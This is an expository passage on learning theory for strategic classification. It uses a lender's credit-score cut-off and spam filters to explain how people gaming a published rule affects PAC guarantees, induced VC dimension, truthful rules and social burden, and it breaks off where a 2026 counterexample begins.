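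Research on this problem usually bounds the error by the distance between the two distributions, according to *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (Kirev, Baltadzhiev and Konstantinov, 2025). It also treats the new distribution as fixed, whatever the learner does. For example, when the lender advertises to younger borrowers, the same people apply whether the cut-off is 600 or 620, so the lender can restore the PAC guarantee by learning from a few hundred of their records.

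When applicants react to the cut-off, each cut-off produces its own distribution, and the lender can't sample from any of them before choosing a rule. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) write D(θ) for the distribution that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. They remark that the distribution's dependence on θ "defeats traditional theory for risk minimization".

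The two problems look alike once the rule is fixed, because the response to a given rule is one new distribution. *Model Transferability With Responsive Decision Subjects* (2021) takes an already trained classifier and bounds how much its performance can change when people respond to it. Choosing the rule is harder, since each candidate has to be judged on a different distribution.

The order of events also matters. *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) studies an email provider and spammers. If the spammers first disclosed how they would change their messages, the provider would only have to train its filter on the changed messages. In practice, the provider usually deploys its filter first, and spammers can probe it before they write.

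In one respect, responses to a rule are easier to handle than shifts in general, which can have any cause. Perdomo and colleagues assume that deploying the same model twice produces the same distribution both times, and a learner can use that regularity.

### A perfect cut-off that misjudges a tenth of applicants

Suppose scores are uniform on [0, 1]. Everyone who scores 0.6 or more repays, and everyone else defaults. The lender has learned the 0.6 cut-off exactly, so its true error is zero, and it publishes the rule. Applicants can raise their scores by up to 0.1 without becoming any more able to repay, for instance by hiding a debt from the lender.

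Applicants who score 0.6 or more have no reason to change. Those between 0.5 and 0.6 raise their scores to 0.6, and those below 0.5 can't reach the cut-off. The lender therefore approves everyone who started above 0.5. The applicants who started between 0.5 and 0.6 are a tenth of the total, and they all default, so the error in use is 0.1.

This follows a general pattern that *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes. People whom the rule already accepts keep their features, while those it rejects change theirs to whichever accepted features take the least effort or money to reach, provided that acceptance is worth more to them than the change requires. The published rule therefore accepts everyone it would have accepted anyway, plus everyone for whom such a change is worthwhile.

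A published cut-off of t therefore works like a secret cut-off of t − 0.1. For cut-offs between 0.1 and 1, the error on the original distribution is |t − 0.6| and the error in use is |t − 0.7|. A learner that meets the PAC standard with ε = 0.05 may choose any cut-off from 0.55 to 0.65, so its error in use is between 5% and 15%. A cut-off of 0.7 would make no mistakes in use, but it misclassifies 10% of the original pool, and ERM will not choose it once a record falls between 0.6 and 0.7.

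More data can even make the learned rule worse. The lowest score among applicants who repaid can only fall as records accumulate. If a lender uses that score as its cut-off, the cut-off approaches 0.6 from above, and once it is below 0.7, the rule's error in use rises towards 10%.

Testing the rule on held-back records would not reveal the problem. Servedio notes that the usual train-and-test procedure in machine learning corresponds to measuring accuracy on the training distribution. The held-back records, like the training records, date from before the lender published its rule, and the cut-off of 0.6 classifies all of them correctly.

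The 10% figure depends on the uniform distribution. If 40% of applicants score between 0.5 and 0.6, the same cut-off has an error in use of 40%, although its true error is still zero. A bound on the true error that holds for every distribution therefore gives no useful bound on the error in use.

A lender might try to keep its cut-off secret. Hardt and colleagues mention that fear of gaming is a common reason for secrecy in credit scoring, but they consider secrecy a fragile defence because information can leak and outsiders can often work out the rule from its decisions.

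The failure has two equivalent descriptions. In the first, the distribution of observed scores has changed, so nobody now scores between 0.5 and 0.6 and a tenth of applicants score exactly 0.6. In the second, the distribution of true scores has not changed, but the lender no longer sees the true scores.

### When ERM always picks a bad rule

*Incentive-Aware PAC Learning* (Zhang and Conitzer, 2021) uses the second description. It keeps the distribution of true features fixed and assumes that nobody manipulated the training records. The strategic loss is the rate at which the best decision a person can obtain by changing features differs from that person's true label.

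The example has three feature values, here called low, middle and high. Half of all applicants are low and default, the other half are middle and repay, and nobody is truly high. Low applicants can pass for middle but not for high, and middle applicants can pass for high. The class contains all eight possible rules.

| Values the rule accepts | Error on true features | Error in use |
|---|---|---|
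| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Low | 1 | 1 |
| Middle | 0 | 1/2 |
| High | 1/2 | 0 |
| Low and middle | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Low and high | 1 | 1/2 |
| Middle and high | 0 | 1/2 |
| All | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Eight records are enough to include both kinds of applicant with probability above 99%. ERM then returns one of the two rules that accept middle and reject low. Once the rule is in use, low applicants pass for middle, so either rule accepts everyone and is wrong half the time. The rule that accepts only high would make no mistakes in use, because middle applicants can pass for high and low applicants cannot. But it rejects every applicant in the training records, so its error on those records is the same as that of a rule that rejects everyone.

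No applicant's true value is high, so a rule's decision on that value doesn't affect its true error. A PAC learner can safely ignore such an unnatural input when nobody reacts to the rule, but here half the applicants present it under the best rule. Minimizing the strategic loss on the sample would find this rule, but doing so requires knowing which values each applicant can present.

### Different kinds of response

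An applicant who games the lender's rule wants approval, whether or not approval would be a mistake. Zhang and Conitzer contrast this with earlier work in which the data always change to cause misclassification. Suppose that each score in the cut-off example can move by up to 0.1 in either direction, and does so whenever that would cause a mistake. With a cut-off of 0.6, the lender then wrongly approves the applicants between 0.5 and 0.6 and wrongly refuses those between 0.6 and 0.7, an error of 20%. No other cut-off does better. If applicants move their scores only to gain approval, a cut-off of 0.7 completely offsets the gaming. Brückner and Scheffer argue that worst-case assumptions are often too pessimistic, because a fraudster's interest in profit is not exactly opposed to an email provider's interests.

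Predictions can also change the outcome while the features stay the same. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a bank charges a high interest rate to a customer who seems risky, and the high rate makes default more likely.

Kirev and colleagues model a navigation app whose predictions of heavy traffic lead people to avoid the road. If a road has an 80% chance of heavy traffic and drivers don't respond to the app, predicting heavy traffic is wrong 20% of the time. Now suppose that predicting heavy traffic halves the chance of heavy traffic, and predicting a clear road halves the chance that the road is clear. Predicting heavy traffic is then wrong 60% of the time, and predicting a clear road is wrong 90% of the time. The response raises the lowest achievable error from 20% to 60%, so even perfect knowledge of the original distribution would not bring the error back to 20%.

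The people in the training sample may react as well. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, classify learning problems by whether predictions affect the sample, the population, both or neither. Ordinary ERM is the case where they affect neither. One of their examples is an app that a company tests on selected drivers in San Francisco before releasing it across the whole Bay Area. The test drivers change their routes because of the predictions, so later versions of the model learn from records of driving that earlier versions influenced. These records are accurate, unlike those that someone falsifies to influence the rule. In the worst case, people's reactions make the predictions come true in the sample but fail in the wider population.

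The table lists the assumptions that fail under each kind of response. In its first four rows the training records predate the response.

| Response | Example | Assumptions that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming | An applicant hides a debt to reach the cut-off | One distribution; unaffected by the rule; true features |
| Improvement | An applicant pays off debts and becomes more likely to repay | One distribution; unaffected by the rule; fixed labels |
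| Hostile change | An attacker alters applications in whichever direction causes a mistake | One distribution; unaffected by the rule; true features |
| Change in outcomes | A high interest rate pushes a borrower into default | One distribution; unaffected by the rule; fixed labels |
| Dishonest training data | Someone plants false repayment records before the lender learns its rule | One distribution; honest records; independent draws, if one person plants many records |

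## Restoring the guarantee when the possible moves are known

If a lender knows which scores each applicant can present, it can use its old records to work out how many mistakes any cut-off would make once applicants respond to it. PAC theory then applies to those mistakes, although the number of records required may be very different.

### A game in which the lender moves first

Hardt and colleagues model this as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury, the lender, publishes a classifier f. Contestant, who stands for all the applicants, sees f and chooses which value Δ(x) to present for each feature value x. Changing x to x′ costs c(x, x′), and both players know c. Jury's payoff is the probability that f(Δ(x)) matches the true label of the original x. Contestant's payoff is the average of f(Δ(x)) − c(x, Δ(x)), where f is 1 for approval and −1 for refusal.

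In a *Stackelberg game*, one player commits to a move before the other responds. The lender solves this game by predicting the applicants' best response to each rule it could publish, then publishing the rule that performs best after they respond.

Brückner and Scheffer had already used this order of moves for spam filters, which they tested on four email collections. They trained each filter on 400 of the 4,000 oldest messages in a collection and ran it on the later ones. Filters built to anticipate a sender who only wants messages delivered beat ordinary filters on three collections. On the fourth, which covers only about three months, they had little advantage. This evidence is indirect, because the spammers were responding to the filters of their day, not to the ones in the experiment.

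Brückner and Scheffer define the best move by its loss on the training sample. Hardt and colleagues define it over the whole distribution, so they also have to show that a rule chosen from a sample will do well on new applicants.

### From costs to reachable points

When there are only two labels, all that matters about a move is whether approval is worth its cost. In Hardt and colleagues' game, approval is worth 2 more than refusal, so an applicant whom the rule would refuse moves only if some accepted value costs less than 2 to reach.

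Suppose a loan is worth $1,000 to every applicant, and raising a score by 0.01 costs $100. Applicants will pay for a rise of up to 0.1. A rise of 0.05 costs $500, but the same people would get loans if that rise cost $5.

The lender can therefore replace the costs with a manipulation graph. It draws an arrow x → x′ whenever someone with features x would present x′ to get approved, and an arrow from every x to itself. Zhang and Conitzer start from the arrows and point out that, with two labels, costs would add nothing. Costs would matter if there were three outcomes, such as denial, a small loan worth $300 and a large one worth $1,000. An applicant might then pay $500 to qualify for the large loan but not for the small one, and a single set of arrows could not describe both choices.

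People may also value approval differently, and some may not want it. Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues (2021), in *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification*, give the example of COVID-19 testing early in the pandemic, when some people without paid leave preferred not to get tested. Their model gives each person a number r for how much that person wants the positive label, which is negative if the person would rather avoid it. They treat r as an extra feature that nobody can change, so a person's response depends on both x and r. The lender then has to know r for every record in its sample.

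### The induced class

For any rule h, let ĥ be the rule that describes the decisions h produces in terms of people's original features:

ĥ(x) = 1 if h(x′) = 1 for some x′ with x → x′, and ĥ(x) = 0 otherwise.

The *strategic loss* of h is the ordinary error of ĥ on D, the probability that ĥ(x) ≠ y. Because ĥ already accounts for people's responses, D does not change with the rule, and the lender can again use records from D.

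The rules ĥ, for all h in H, form the *induced class* Ĥ, and its VC dimension d is the *strategic VC dimension*. Zhang and Conitzer prove that ERM works if it minimizes the strategic loss on the sample instead of the ordinary error. With a number of records of order

(d + log(1/δ))/ε²,

it returns, with probability at least 1 − δ, a rule whose strategic loss is within ε of the lowest in H. They also prove that, up to a constant factor, no learner can manage with fewer.

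Both halves of the proof translate the problem into ordinary PAC learning. The strategic loss of h equals the ordinary error of ĥ, both on the sample and on D. If h has the lowest strategic loss on the sample, then ĥ has the lowest sample error in Ĥ, and the agnostic theorem for Ĥ bounds its true error. Conversely, a learner that found a good h with fewer records than the agnostic lower bound for Ĥ requires would also find a good ĥ with that many records, contradicting the bound.

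The lender from before chooses among 1,000 whole-number cut-offs. The true cut-off is 600, and applicants can add up to 100 points to their scores. A published cut-off of t accepts the same applicants as a secret one of t − 100, so the cut-offs up to 101 all accept everybody and the induced class has only 900 different rules. One of them is perfect, and the lender gets it by publishing 700. By the finite-class bound, 229 records are enough for an error in use of at most 5% with 99% confidence, compared with 231 when nobody responds. The lender only has to count a record as approved whenever its score plus 100 reaches the cut-off, and it can check its choice on held-back records the same way.

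The problem is realizable here because the *induced* class contains a perfect rule, which is different from H containing one. If the true cut-off were 950, the lender would have to publish a cut-off of 1,050, which is above the scale's maximum of 1,000.

### The dimension can fall or rise

Zhang and Conitzer give one example in which responses reduce the VC dimension from infinity to 1, and another in which they raise it from 1 to any number.

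In the first example, a bank selects customers by their savings, which they prove with a statement. Customers can move money elsewhere before the statement date, so they can under-report their savings but not over-report them. There are four levels of savings, $0, $1,000, $2,000 and $3,000, with an arrow from each level to every lower one. A rule can accept any subset of these levels, so there are 16 possible rules. If the bank accepts only statements showing exactly $1,000, customers with more can present $1,000 too, so the rule works like a cut-off at $1,000. Likewise, any rule that accepts at least one level accepts everyone at or above its lowest accepted level. The 16 rules therefore produce only five labelings, the four cut-offs and the one that rejects everyone.

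The same thing happens when savings can be any non-negative number. The class of all rules has infinite VC dimension, so without under-reporting no number of records would be enough. With under-reporting, the induced class consists of cut-offs and has VC dimension 1.

The bank needs fewer records because it has fewer outcomes to choose from, but all of those outcomes may be bad. Suppose a charity wants to serve only people with less than $1,000, who make up 30% of its applicants. Any rule that accepts one of them also accepts everyone who has more, so the charity's best rule is to refuse everybody, which gives an error of 30%. *Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents* (2025) considers the extreme case in which everyone can present any features at all. Every rule then accepts everybody or nobody. If each label applies to more than a fraction ε of the population,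 no learner can reduce the strategic loss to ε.

The example in which the dimension rises uses rules that each accept a single point. Such a class has VC dimension 1 because no rule in it accepts two points. Suppose there are four certificates, the lender accepts exactly one of them, and two kinds of applicant, A and B, differ in which ones they can obtain.

| The certificate that the lender accepts | Applicants who can obtain it |
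|---|---|
| P | Neither A nor B |
| Q | Only A |
| R | Only B |
| S | Both A and B |

The four rules label A and B in all four possible ways, so the induced class shatters {A, B} and its dimension is 2. With ten kinds of applicant and 1,024 certificates, one for each subset of the ten, the dimension is 10. The dimension grows because the graph contains a separate destination for each labeling, even though the rules themselves are no more complicated.

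Zhang and Conitzer note that similar constructions make the dimension infinite, and Filmus and colleagues show that it can be infinite even when each point on a line can move only a fixed distance.

### Rules that nobody gains by gaming

A rule h is *incentive compatible*, or truthful, if x → x′ implies h(x) ≥ h(x′). Nobody can then do better by presenting other features, so ĥ = h and the strategic loss is the ordinary error. A lender that considers only the truthful rules in H can use ordinary ERM. These rules belong to both H and Ĥ, so the VC dimension of the restricted class is at most the smaller of VC(H) and VC(Ĥ).

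Suppose an applicant may have a job reference, a savings statement, both or neither, and can withhold a document but not forge one. The arrows run from "both" to the other three profiles, and from "reference only" and "statement only" to "neither". Truthful rules never penalize an extra document. Of the 16 rules on these four profiles, six are truthful:

- accept nobody;
- accept only applicants with both documents;
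- accept everyone with a reference;
- accept everyone with a statement;
- accept everyone with at least one document;
- accept everybody.

Zhang and Conitzer show that the VC dimension of the class of all truthful rules depends only on the graph. It equals the size of the largest set of points in which no point can reach another by following one or more arrows, and they call it the *intrinsic VC dimension*. In the document example it is 2, because "reference only" and "statement only" cannot reach each other, but any three profiles include one that can reach another.

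The dimension is at least this large because truthful rules shatter any set S of points that cannot reach one another. For any subset T of S, the rule that accepts T and everyone who can reach it is truthful, because anyone with an arrow to an accepted person can also reach T. Within S, this rule accepts exactly T. The dimension is no larger because any set larger than the largest such S contains a point x that can reach another point x′. A rule that refused x and accepted x′ would not be truthful, since some arrow along the chain from x to x′ would lead from a refused point to an accepted one. Truthful rules therefore cannot shatter the larger set.

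For any class H the lender starts with, the sample size for truthful rules is of order (k + log(1/δ))/ε², where k is the intrinsic VC dimension. This holds even if H contains every possible rule, where ordinary PAC learning fails on infinite domains. The no-free-lunch theorem still applies when people can't respond, because the graph then has no arrows between different points and k equals the number of points. The bound can also be large when the graph has arrows. If applicants can withhold any of ten documents, there are 1,024 profiles and k is 252, the number of ways to hold exactly five.

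The workshop version of Zhang and Conitzer's paper gives a minimum-cut algorithm that finds the truthful rule with the fewest mistakes on the sample. The algorithm makes each record a node in a network and splits the network into an accepted side and a refused side. Accepting a defaulter or refusing someone who repaid adds 1 to the weight of the split. A link of infinite weight prevents the algorithm from accepting a record while refusing another that can imitate it. If the applicant with both documents defaulted and the one with neither repaid, the best split still makes one mistake, because accepting the applicant with neither document means accepting the one with both as well.

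Without the restriction to truthful rules, the search can be much harder. Hardt and colleagues prove that for general costs it is NP-hard to get close to the best payoff, even if the lender knows the true label of every person in the population. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that no polynomial-time algorithm finds even a local optimum unless P = PLS, where PLS is a class of local search problems. So the sample bound for strategic ERM does not imply that a lender can compute the rule.

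### When truthful rules are enough

A truthful rule may be far less accurate in use than the best rule. In the three-value example, where people can pass only for the next value up, a truthful rule that accepts high must also accept middle, and therefore low. The best truthful rule is wrong half the time, while a rule that accepts only high makes no mistakes.

This loss of accuracy cannot occur if the moves are *transitive*, which means that x → x′ and x′ → x″ imply x → x″. Zhang and Conitzer prove that ĥ is then truthful for every h. Suppose x → x′ and ĥ accepts x′. By the definition of ĥ, h accepts some x″ with x′ → x″. By transitivity x → x″, so ĥ accepts x. The lender can publish ĥ instead of h, which makes the same decisions without giving anyone a reason to change their features. Economists call this the *revelation principle*.

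Withholding documents is transitive, because someone who can discard one document and then another can discard both at once. If the lender accepts only applicants who have a reference and no statement, people with both documents will hide their statements. The lender can instead accept everyone with a reference, so that nobody has to hide anything. The new rule may lie outside H, but it always belongs to Ĥ.

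When moves are transitive, every rule in Ĥ is truthful, so the intrinsic VC dimension also bounds the sample size that strategic ERM needs, whatever H is. If people can under-report their savings, this dimension is 1, because a person with the larger of any two amounts can report the smaller.

The principle fails whenever transitivity fails. If x → x′ and x′ → x″ but x cannot present x″, the rule that accepts only x″ induces a rule that accepts x′ and refuses x. If the induced rule were published, x would present x′ and be accepted. The three-value example has this structure, and so does the lender's cut-off. An applicant with 500 points can present 600 but not 700, and one with 600 can present 700. If the lender publishes a cut-off of 700, it accepts exactly the people whose true score is at least 600. If it publishes 600 instead, it also accepts people with 500 points.

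The accurate cut-off therefore depends on gaming. In the earlier version with scores uniform on [0, 1], the published cut-off of 0.7 avoids mistakes only because qualified applicants between 0.6 and 0.7 raise their scores. The best truthful rule refuses everyone, so it errs on the 40% of applicants who are qualified.

### Wrong moves, altered records and people who stay put

Strategic ERM depends on the graph, so an error in the graph leads to errors in classification. If the lender publishes a threshold of 0.7 expecting applicants to add 0.1, and they can add only 0.05, it refuses everyone with a true score between 0.6 and 0.65, an error of 5%. If they can add 0.2, it accepts everyone with a true score of 0.5 or more, and the error is 10%. More records with true scores would not reveal either mistake.

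A roughly correct model of the costs can still be better than none. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. They estimated the costs from what a spammer would lose by changing a message. The method beat a standard classifier even when these estimates were substantially wrong and there was only a little gaming.

The method also requires unaltered records. Zhang and Conitzer justify this by assuming that people in the training data have no interest in influencing the learner, but acknowledge that the assumption often fails. It can fail even when nobody intends to mislead. Suppose the lender has used the 0.7 cut-off for a year and retrains on that year's applications. Everyone with a true score between 0.6 and 0.7 is recorded as having 0.7, so the lowest recorded score among people who repaid is 0.7. If the lender treats this as a true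 score and adds 0.1, it will publish a cut-off of 0.8 and refuse a tenth of all applicants, all of whom would have repaid.

Finally, the calculation assumes that everyone who can profitably move does so. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, consider this unlikely because people learn about a rule gradually. They cite self-published romance authors who traded tips in private chat groups on how to game Amazon's book recommendations. If only half of the applicants who could move do so, every cut-off between 0.6 and 0.7 has the same error in use, 5%. Raising the cut-off within this range shuts out some defaulters who game, but it also refuses as many good borrowers who don't. If fewer than half move, the lender does best to leave the cut-off at 0.6. Milli and colleagues suggest that an institution could start from the cut-off that ignores gaming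 and raise it slowly.

### The effort that a higher cut-off demands

Even if the graph, the records and the predicted responses are all correct, strategic loss counts only wrong decisions. It ignores what applicants spend to obtain the right ones. Milli and colleagues define the *social burden* of a rule as the least cost that a person with a positive label has to pay for acceptance, averaged over all such people:

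B(f) = E[ min c(x, x′) over all x′ with f(x′) = 1 | y = 1 ].

In the lending example, the people with positive labels are those who would repay, and their true scores lie between 0.6 and 1. Raising a score by 0.01 costs $100.

| Published cut-off | Error in use | Average burden on people who would repay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 10% | $0 |
| 0.65 | 5% | $31 |
| 0.70 | 0% | $125 |
| 0.80 | 10% | $500 |

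With a cut-off of 0.6, only defaulters who score just below it pay to raise their scores. With a cut-off of 0.7, those defaulters can no longer reach it, and good borrowers pay instead. A quarter of all good borrowers score between 0.6 and 0.7, and they spend an average of $500 each to get loans for which they already qualified. Cut-offs of 0.6 and 0.8 have the same error in use, but good borrowers pay nothing at 0.6 and an average of $500 at 0.8.

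Milli and colleagues prove that the trade-off holds whenever reaching a higher probability of repayment always costs more and moving to a lower one is free. Every rule then has the same accuracy in use and the same burden as some cut-off on the probability of repayment. As the cut-off rises, accuracy in use climbs to a peak and then declines, while the burden never falls. Any rule more accurate in use than the best rule that ignores gaming therefore also imposes a larger burden. Cut-offs beyond the peak are worse on both counts, so the lender's reasonable choices lie between 0.6 and 0.7.

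The lender chooses the top of that range because it commits first and considers only accuracy. Milli and colleagues also look at Nash equilibria, in which each side's choice is the best reply to the other's. In the example, these are the cut-offs from 0.65 to 0.7. At 0.65, half of the applicants who raised their scores to the cut-off will repay, so the lender has no reason to refuse them.

The burden can also fall unequally. If raising a score costs one group twice as much, its average burden at a cut-off of 0.7 is $250 instead of $125. Its members can now afford a rise of only 0.05, so the lender also refuses those who score between 0.6 and 0.65, an eighth of the group's good borrowers. Milli and colleagues prove that if one group has proportionally higher costs, the gap between the two groups' burdens widens or stays the same as the cut-off rises. Under a further condition on costs, the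 same holds if one group's good borrowers tend to have lower scores. They found this difference in 301,536 American credit scores, where Black borrowers who repaid tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. The size of the resulting gap is less certain, because they assumed a linear cost of raising a score rather than measuring it.

Accuracy and burden are less tightly linked for rules that a learner fits to data. In the experiments of *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026), models of similar accuracy imposed very different burdens, and the most accurate models consistently imposed lower burdens than models of middling accuracy. This is compatible with Milli and colleagues' theorem, because the theorem concerns improvements on the best rule that ignores gaming, and many of the fitted models were inaccurate for other reasons. A lender can therefore sometimes reduce the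 burden without losing much accuracy. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) does this with regularization, which adds a penalty for bad social outcomes to the quantity the learner minimizes.

Milli and colleagues count the applicants' spending as a pure cost because it does not make them more likely to repay. They accept that a burden on good borrowers might be justified if the same rule led others to become good borrowers.

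## When an easy class stays easy and when it does not

A class is learnable under gaming exactly when its induced class has finite VC dimension. In the certificate example, gaming raised that dimension from 1 to 10, and a larger example could raise it further. So whether a PAC-learnable class stays learnable depends on what people can do and on what the rules look like.

### A limited number of moves per person

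*Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Mansour and colleagues, 2024) shows that a learnable class stays learnable if nobody can present more than k values besides their own. If the original class has VC dimension d, the induced class has VC dimension at most of order d log(kd).

The proof is by counting labelings. Suppose the induced class shatters m people, who together can present at most m(k + 1) values. Two rules that agree on all of those values make the same decision about each person, so the induced class labels the m people in no more ways than H labels m(k + 1) values. By Sauer's lemma, that number grows only polynomially with m. Shattering requires 2^m labelings, which exceeds this polynomial bound once m is large enough.

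For d = 1, Sauer's lemma allows at most m(k + 1) + 1 labelings of m people with k moves each, and shattering them takes 2^m. With ten moves each, six people might be shattered, since that takes 64 labelings and the lemma allows 67, but seven cannot be, since that takes 128 and the lemma allows only 78. At most 13 people can be shattered with a thousand moves each, and at most 24 with a million. In the certificate example, each of the ten kinds of applicant could obtain 512 certificates. The limit for k = 512 is 12, so the dimension of 10 was close to the worst case.

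Cohen and colleagues also show that the factor log k is sometimes necessary. In a version of their example, three applicants can each get a letter from any of eight referees, numbered 0 to 7. A feature value records who holds the letter and who wrote it. Rule j accepts an applicant only if the letter is from referee j and the applicant's digit in the three-digit binary form of j is 1. Since 5 is 101 in binary, rule 5 accepts the first and third applicants if they bring a letter from referee 5. The eight rules label the three applicants in all eight possible ways, so the induced class has dimension at least 3, which is log₂ 8.

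The original class has VC dimension only 1, because no two letters can be labeled in all four ways. If the letters come from different referees, no rule accepts both. If they come from the same referee j, every rule except rule j refuses both, so the class produces at most two labelings. With d separate copies of the example, the dimension rises from d to at least d log₂ k.

A lender that minimizes strategic loss therefore needs on the order of (d log(kd) + log(1/δ))/ε² records. It needs to know only which values the people in its sample could have presented, not the whole manipulation graph. If applicants are already manipulating their features while it collects the records, it can approve everyone for a while. Nobody then has a reason to change their features, so the lender sees the true ones.

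If scores are whole numbers that can rise by up to 100 points, k is 100, and any class of VC dimension 1 induces a class of VC dimension at most 9. If the lender records scores to two decimal places, k is 10,000 and the limit is 17. *Strategic Classification with Non-Linear Classifiers* (Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld, 2025) points out that the bound gives no finite limit when k is infinite, as it is when scores can be any real number. A guarantee for that case has to use some other property of the rules or the moves.

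### Linear rules when everyone faces the same costs

A linear rule approves an applicant when a weighted sum of features, w·x, reaches a threshold b. Suppose applicants will change their features by a straight-line distance of up to α to gain approval. Refused applicants within α of the boundary then move straight to it, all in the same direction. If w has length 1, publishing the rule w·x ≥ b therefore has the same effect as secretly using w·x ≥ b − α, as with the lender's cut-offs. The second rule is also linear, so the induced class is the original class, with VC dimension n + 1 for n features.

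Sundaram and colleagues extend this result to people who place different values on approval and to any cost given by a seminorm. With a seminorm, doubling a change doubles its cost, and two changes together cost no more than the sum of their separate costs. The dimension is still at most n + 1, provided that a given change costs the same for everyone, whatever their starting point.

The proof scales w so that spending one unit can raise w·x by at most 1. A person who values approval at r gets it exactly when w·x − b + r ≥ 0. This also covers people with negative r, who will spend up to |r| to be refused. For m people, the signs of these m numbers are the decisions. As w and b vary, the list of m numbers stays in a flat space of at most n + 1 dimensions. A flat space with fewer than m dimensions misses at least one of the 2^m sign patterns, so linear rules cannot shatter n + 2 people.

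The dimension falls by one for each independent direction in which changes are free. If people can freely alter their recorded savings up or down, any rule that gives weight to savings lets everyone choose their own decision. The other rules use only income, so the dimension for income and savings falls from 3 to 2.

Linear rules also stay easy to learn when the loss counts something other than wrong decisions. *Learning Losses for Strategic Classification* (2022) studies a loss with a component that counts people whom the rule rejects but who can move to an accepted point. When everyone can move a fixed distance, these people lie in a strip beside the boundary, and the class of such strips has VC dimension at most 2n + 2. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) allows some responses to change the true label. Given an oracle for the labels people would have after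 responding, it shows that the resulting class of losses has dimension below 11(n + 1).

### When costs differ between people

If each person can have a different cost function, linear rules may become unlearnable even with only two features. Sundaram and colleagues prove this with a construction in which everyone wants approval and has practically the same features.

We can draw a circle around m such people and mark 2^m points on it, one for each possible group of them. Each person can move anywhere within a polygon whose corners are the points for the groups that include that person. (The proof adds the mirror image of each corner so that the cost of moving is a norm.) To approve exactly one group, the lender draws a line that separates that group's point from all the other marked points. Each member's polygon then has a corner beyond the line, and nobody else's polygon crosses it. Lines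 can therefore label the m people in all 2^m ways. Since this works for every m, the strategic VC dimension is infinite.

Without gaming, a line could hardly separate these people. The extra complexity comes from the costs, because the polygons need more corners as m grows.

*Separable* costs have the opposite effect. Hardt and colleagues used costs of this kind, which have the form

c(x, z) = max(c₂(z) − c₁(x), 0).

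Here c₂(z) describes how hard it is to present z, and c₁(x) how easily a person with features x can do so. Sundaram and colleagues prove that, for costs of this form, the strategic VC dimension of *any* class of rules is at most 2 if nobody is indifferent to the decision, and at most 1 if everyone wants approval.

People who want approval can be ranked by c₁(x) + r. A person is willing to present z to get approved when c₂(z) is no more than this sum, so higher-ranked people are willing to present everything that lower-ranked people are. No rule can therefore approve a person and refuse someone ranked higher. People who want refusal have a ranking of their own. Among any three people who want one outcome or the other, two belong to the same ranking, so no class shatters all three. Indifferent people never change what they present, so the original class labels them as usual, and its dimension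 may be infinite.

Sundaram and colleagues consider separable costs unrealistic, because they imply that for any two profiles, at least one can pass for the other at no cost. If one student averages 80 in mathematics and 95 in literature and another has the reverse marks, at least one of them could pass for the other at no cost. As in the savings example, the low dimension can also come with lower accuracy, here because the ranking may have little to do with repayment.

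### Finding a linear rule

A rule can be hard to compute even when its class has a small VC dimension. Even without gaming, finding the linear rule with the fewest mistakes on a sample is NP-hard when no linear rule is perfect. Sundaram and colleagues therefore study samples that some linear rule classifies perfectly after everyone responds. Without gaming, linear programming finds a perfect linear rule when one exists.

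| Costs | Who wants approval | Strategic VC dimension | ERM when a perfect rule exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same for everyone | Every defaulter at least as much as any good borrower | At most n + 1 | Polynomial time |
| Same for everyone | Any pattern | At most n + 1 | NP-hard |
| Differ between people | No defaulter prefers refusal, and no good borrower prefers approval | Can be infinite | Polynomial time |
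| Differ between people | Every defaulter at least as much as any good borrower | Can be infinite | NP-hard |

With common costs, the difficulty is that w must have size exactly 1, which makes the set of candidate rules non-convex. The algorithm instead allows any size up to 1, which makes the problem convex and efficiently solvable. If the solution has size s below 1, the algorithm has to multiply w and b by 1/s, and this may change some decisions. Lowering the threshold by c corrects them if c is at least (1/s − 1)r for every good borrower and at most (1/s − 1)r for every defaulter. Such a c exists when every defaulter wants approval at least as much as every good borrower does.

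The condition holds if everyone values a loan equally, so if applicants also have the same costs, the lender can find a perfect linear rule in polynomial time. The condition fails if some good borrower wants a loan more than some defaulter does. The hardness results apply only to ERM, and Sundaram and colleagues leave open whether another algorithm could learn efficiently. In the third row of the table, the lender can find a rule that fits its sample, but no sample size guarantees that the rule will work on new applicants.

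### Curved boundaries

People facing a curved boundary move in different directions, so the induced rule may have a different shape from the published one. If the published rule accepts a disc of radius ρ and people can move a distance α, the induced rule accepts a disc of radius ρ + α. No induced rule can accept only a disc of radius less than α. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld conclude that neural networks and other classes that can approximate any rule lose this ability when people game the published rule.

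The lost flexibility can cause errors that no amount of data removes. Suppose applicants can move their scores by up to 0.1 in either direction, and equal numbers start at 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51. Those at 0.50 repay and the others default. To approve the good borrowers, a rule must accept some score between 0.40 and 0.60, but every score in that range can also be reached from 0.49 or 0.51. The rule therefore approves at least as many defaulters as good borrowers. Every rule misclassifies at least a third of applicants, although a rule that accepts only 0.50 would make no errors if nobody changed their score.

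These limits on individual rules do not always make the class simpler. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld took random polynomial rules of degree 1 to 10 and measured the polynomial degree needed to approximate each induced boundary. As people's reach grew, the required degree rose above the original because the induced boundaries developed sharp corners. With a very long reach, the required degree dropped considerably for rules that started with a high degree, because most of their detail disappeared.

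For rules that accept the inside of a polytope (a many-dimensional polygon) with v corners, they proved that the induced dimension is at most of order vn² log v, the same order as the known bound without gaming. They also proved that gaming cannot lower the dimension of a class that has finite VC dimension and still contains each of its rules after the features are rescaled. They found no class whose dimension went from finite to infinite when a norm determined everyone's costs, and they conjectured that none exists.

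### A simple class that becomes unlearnable

In May 2026, Filmus, Rosenfeld and colleagues disproved the conjecture with a class on the real line. The original class has VC dimension 1, and each person can move a fixed distance in either direction.

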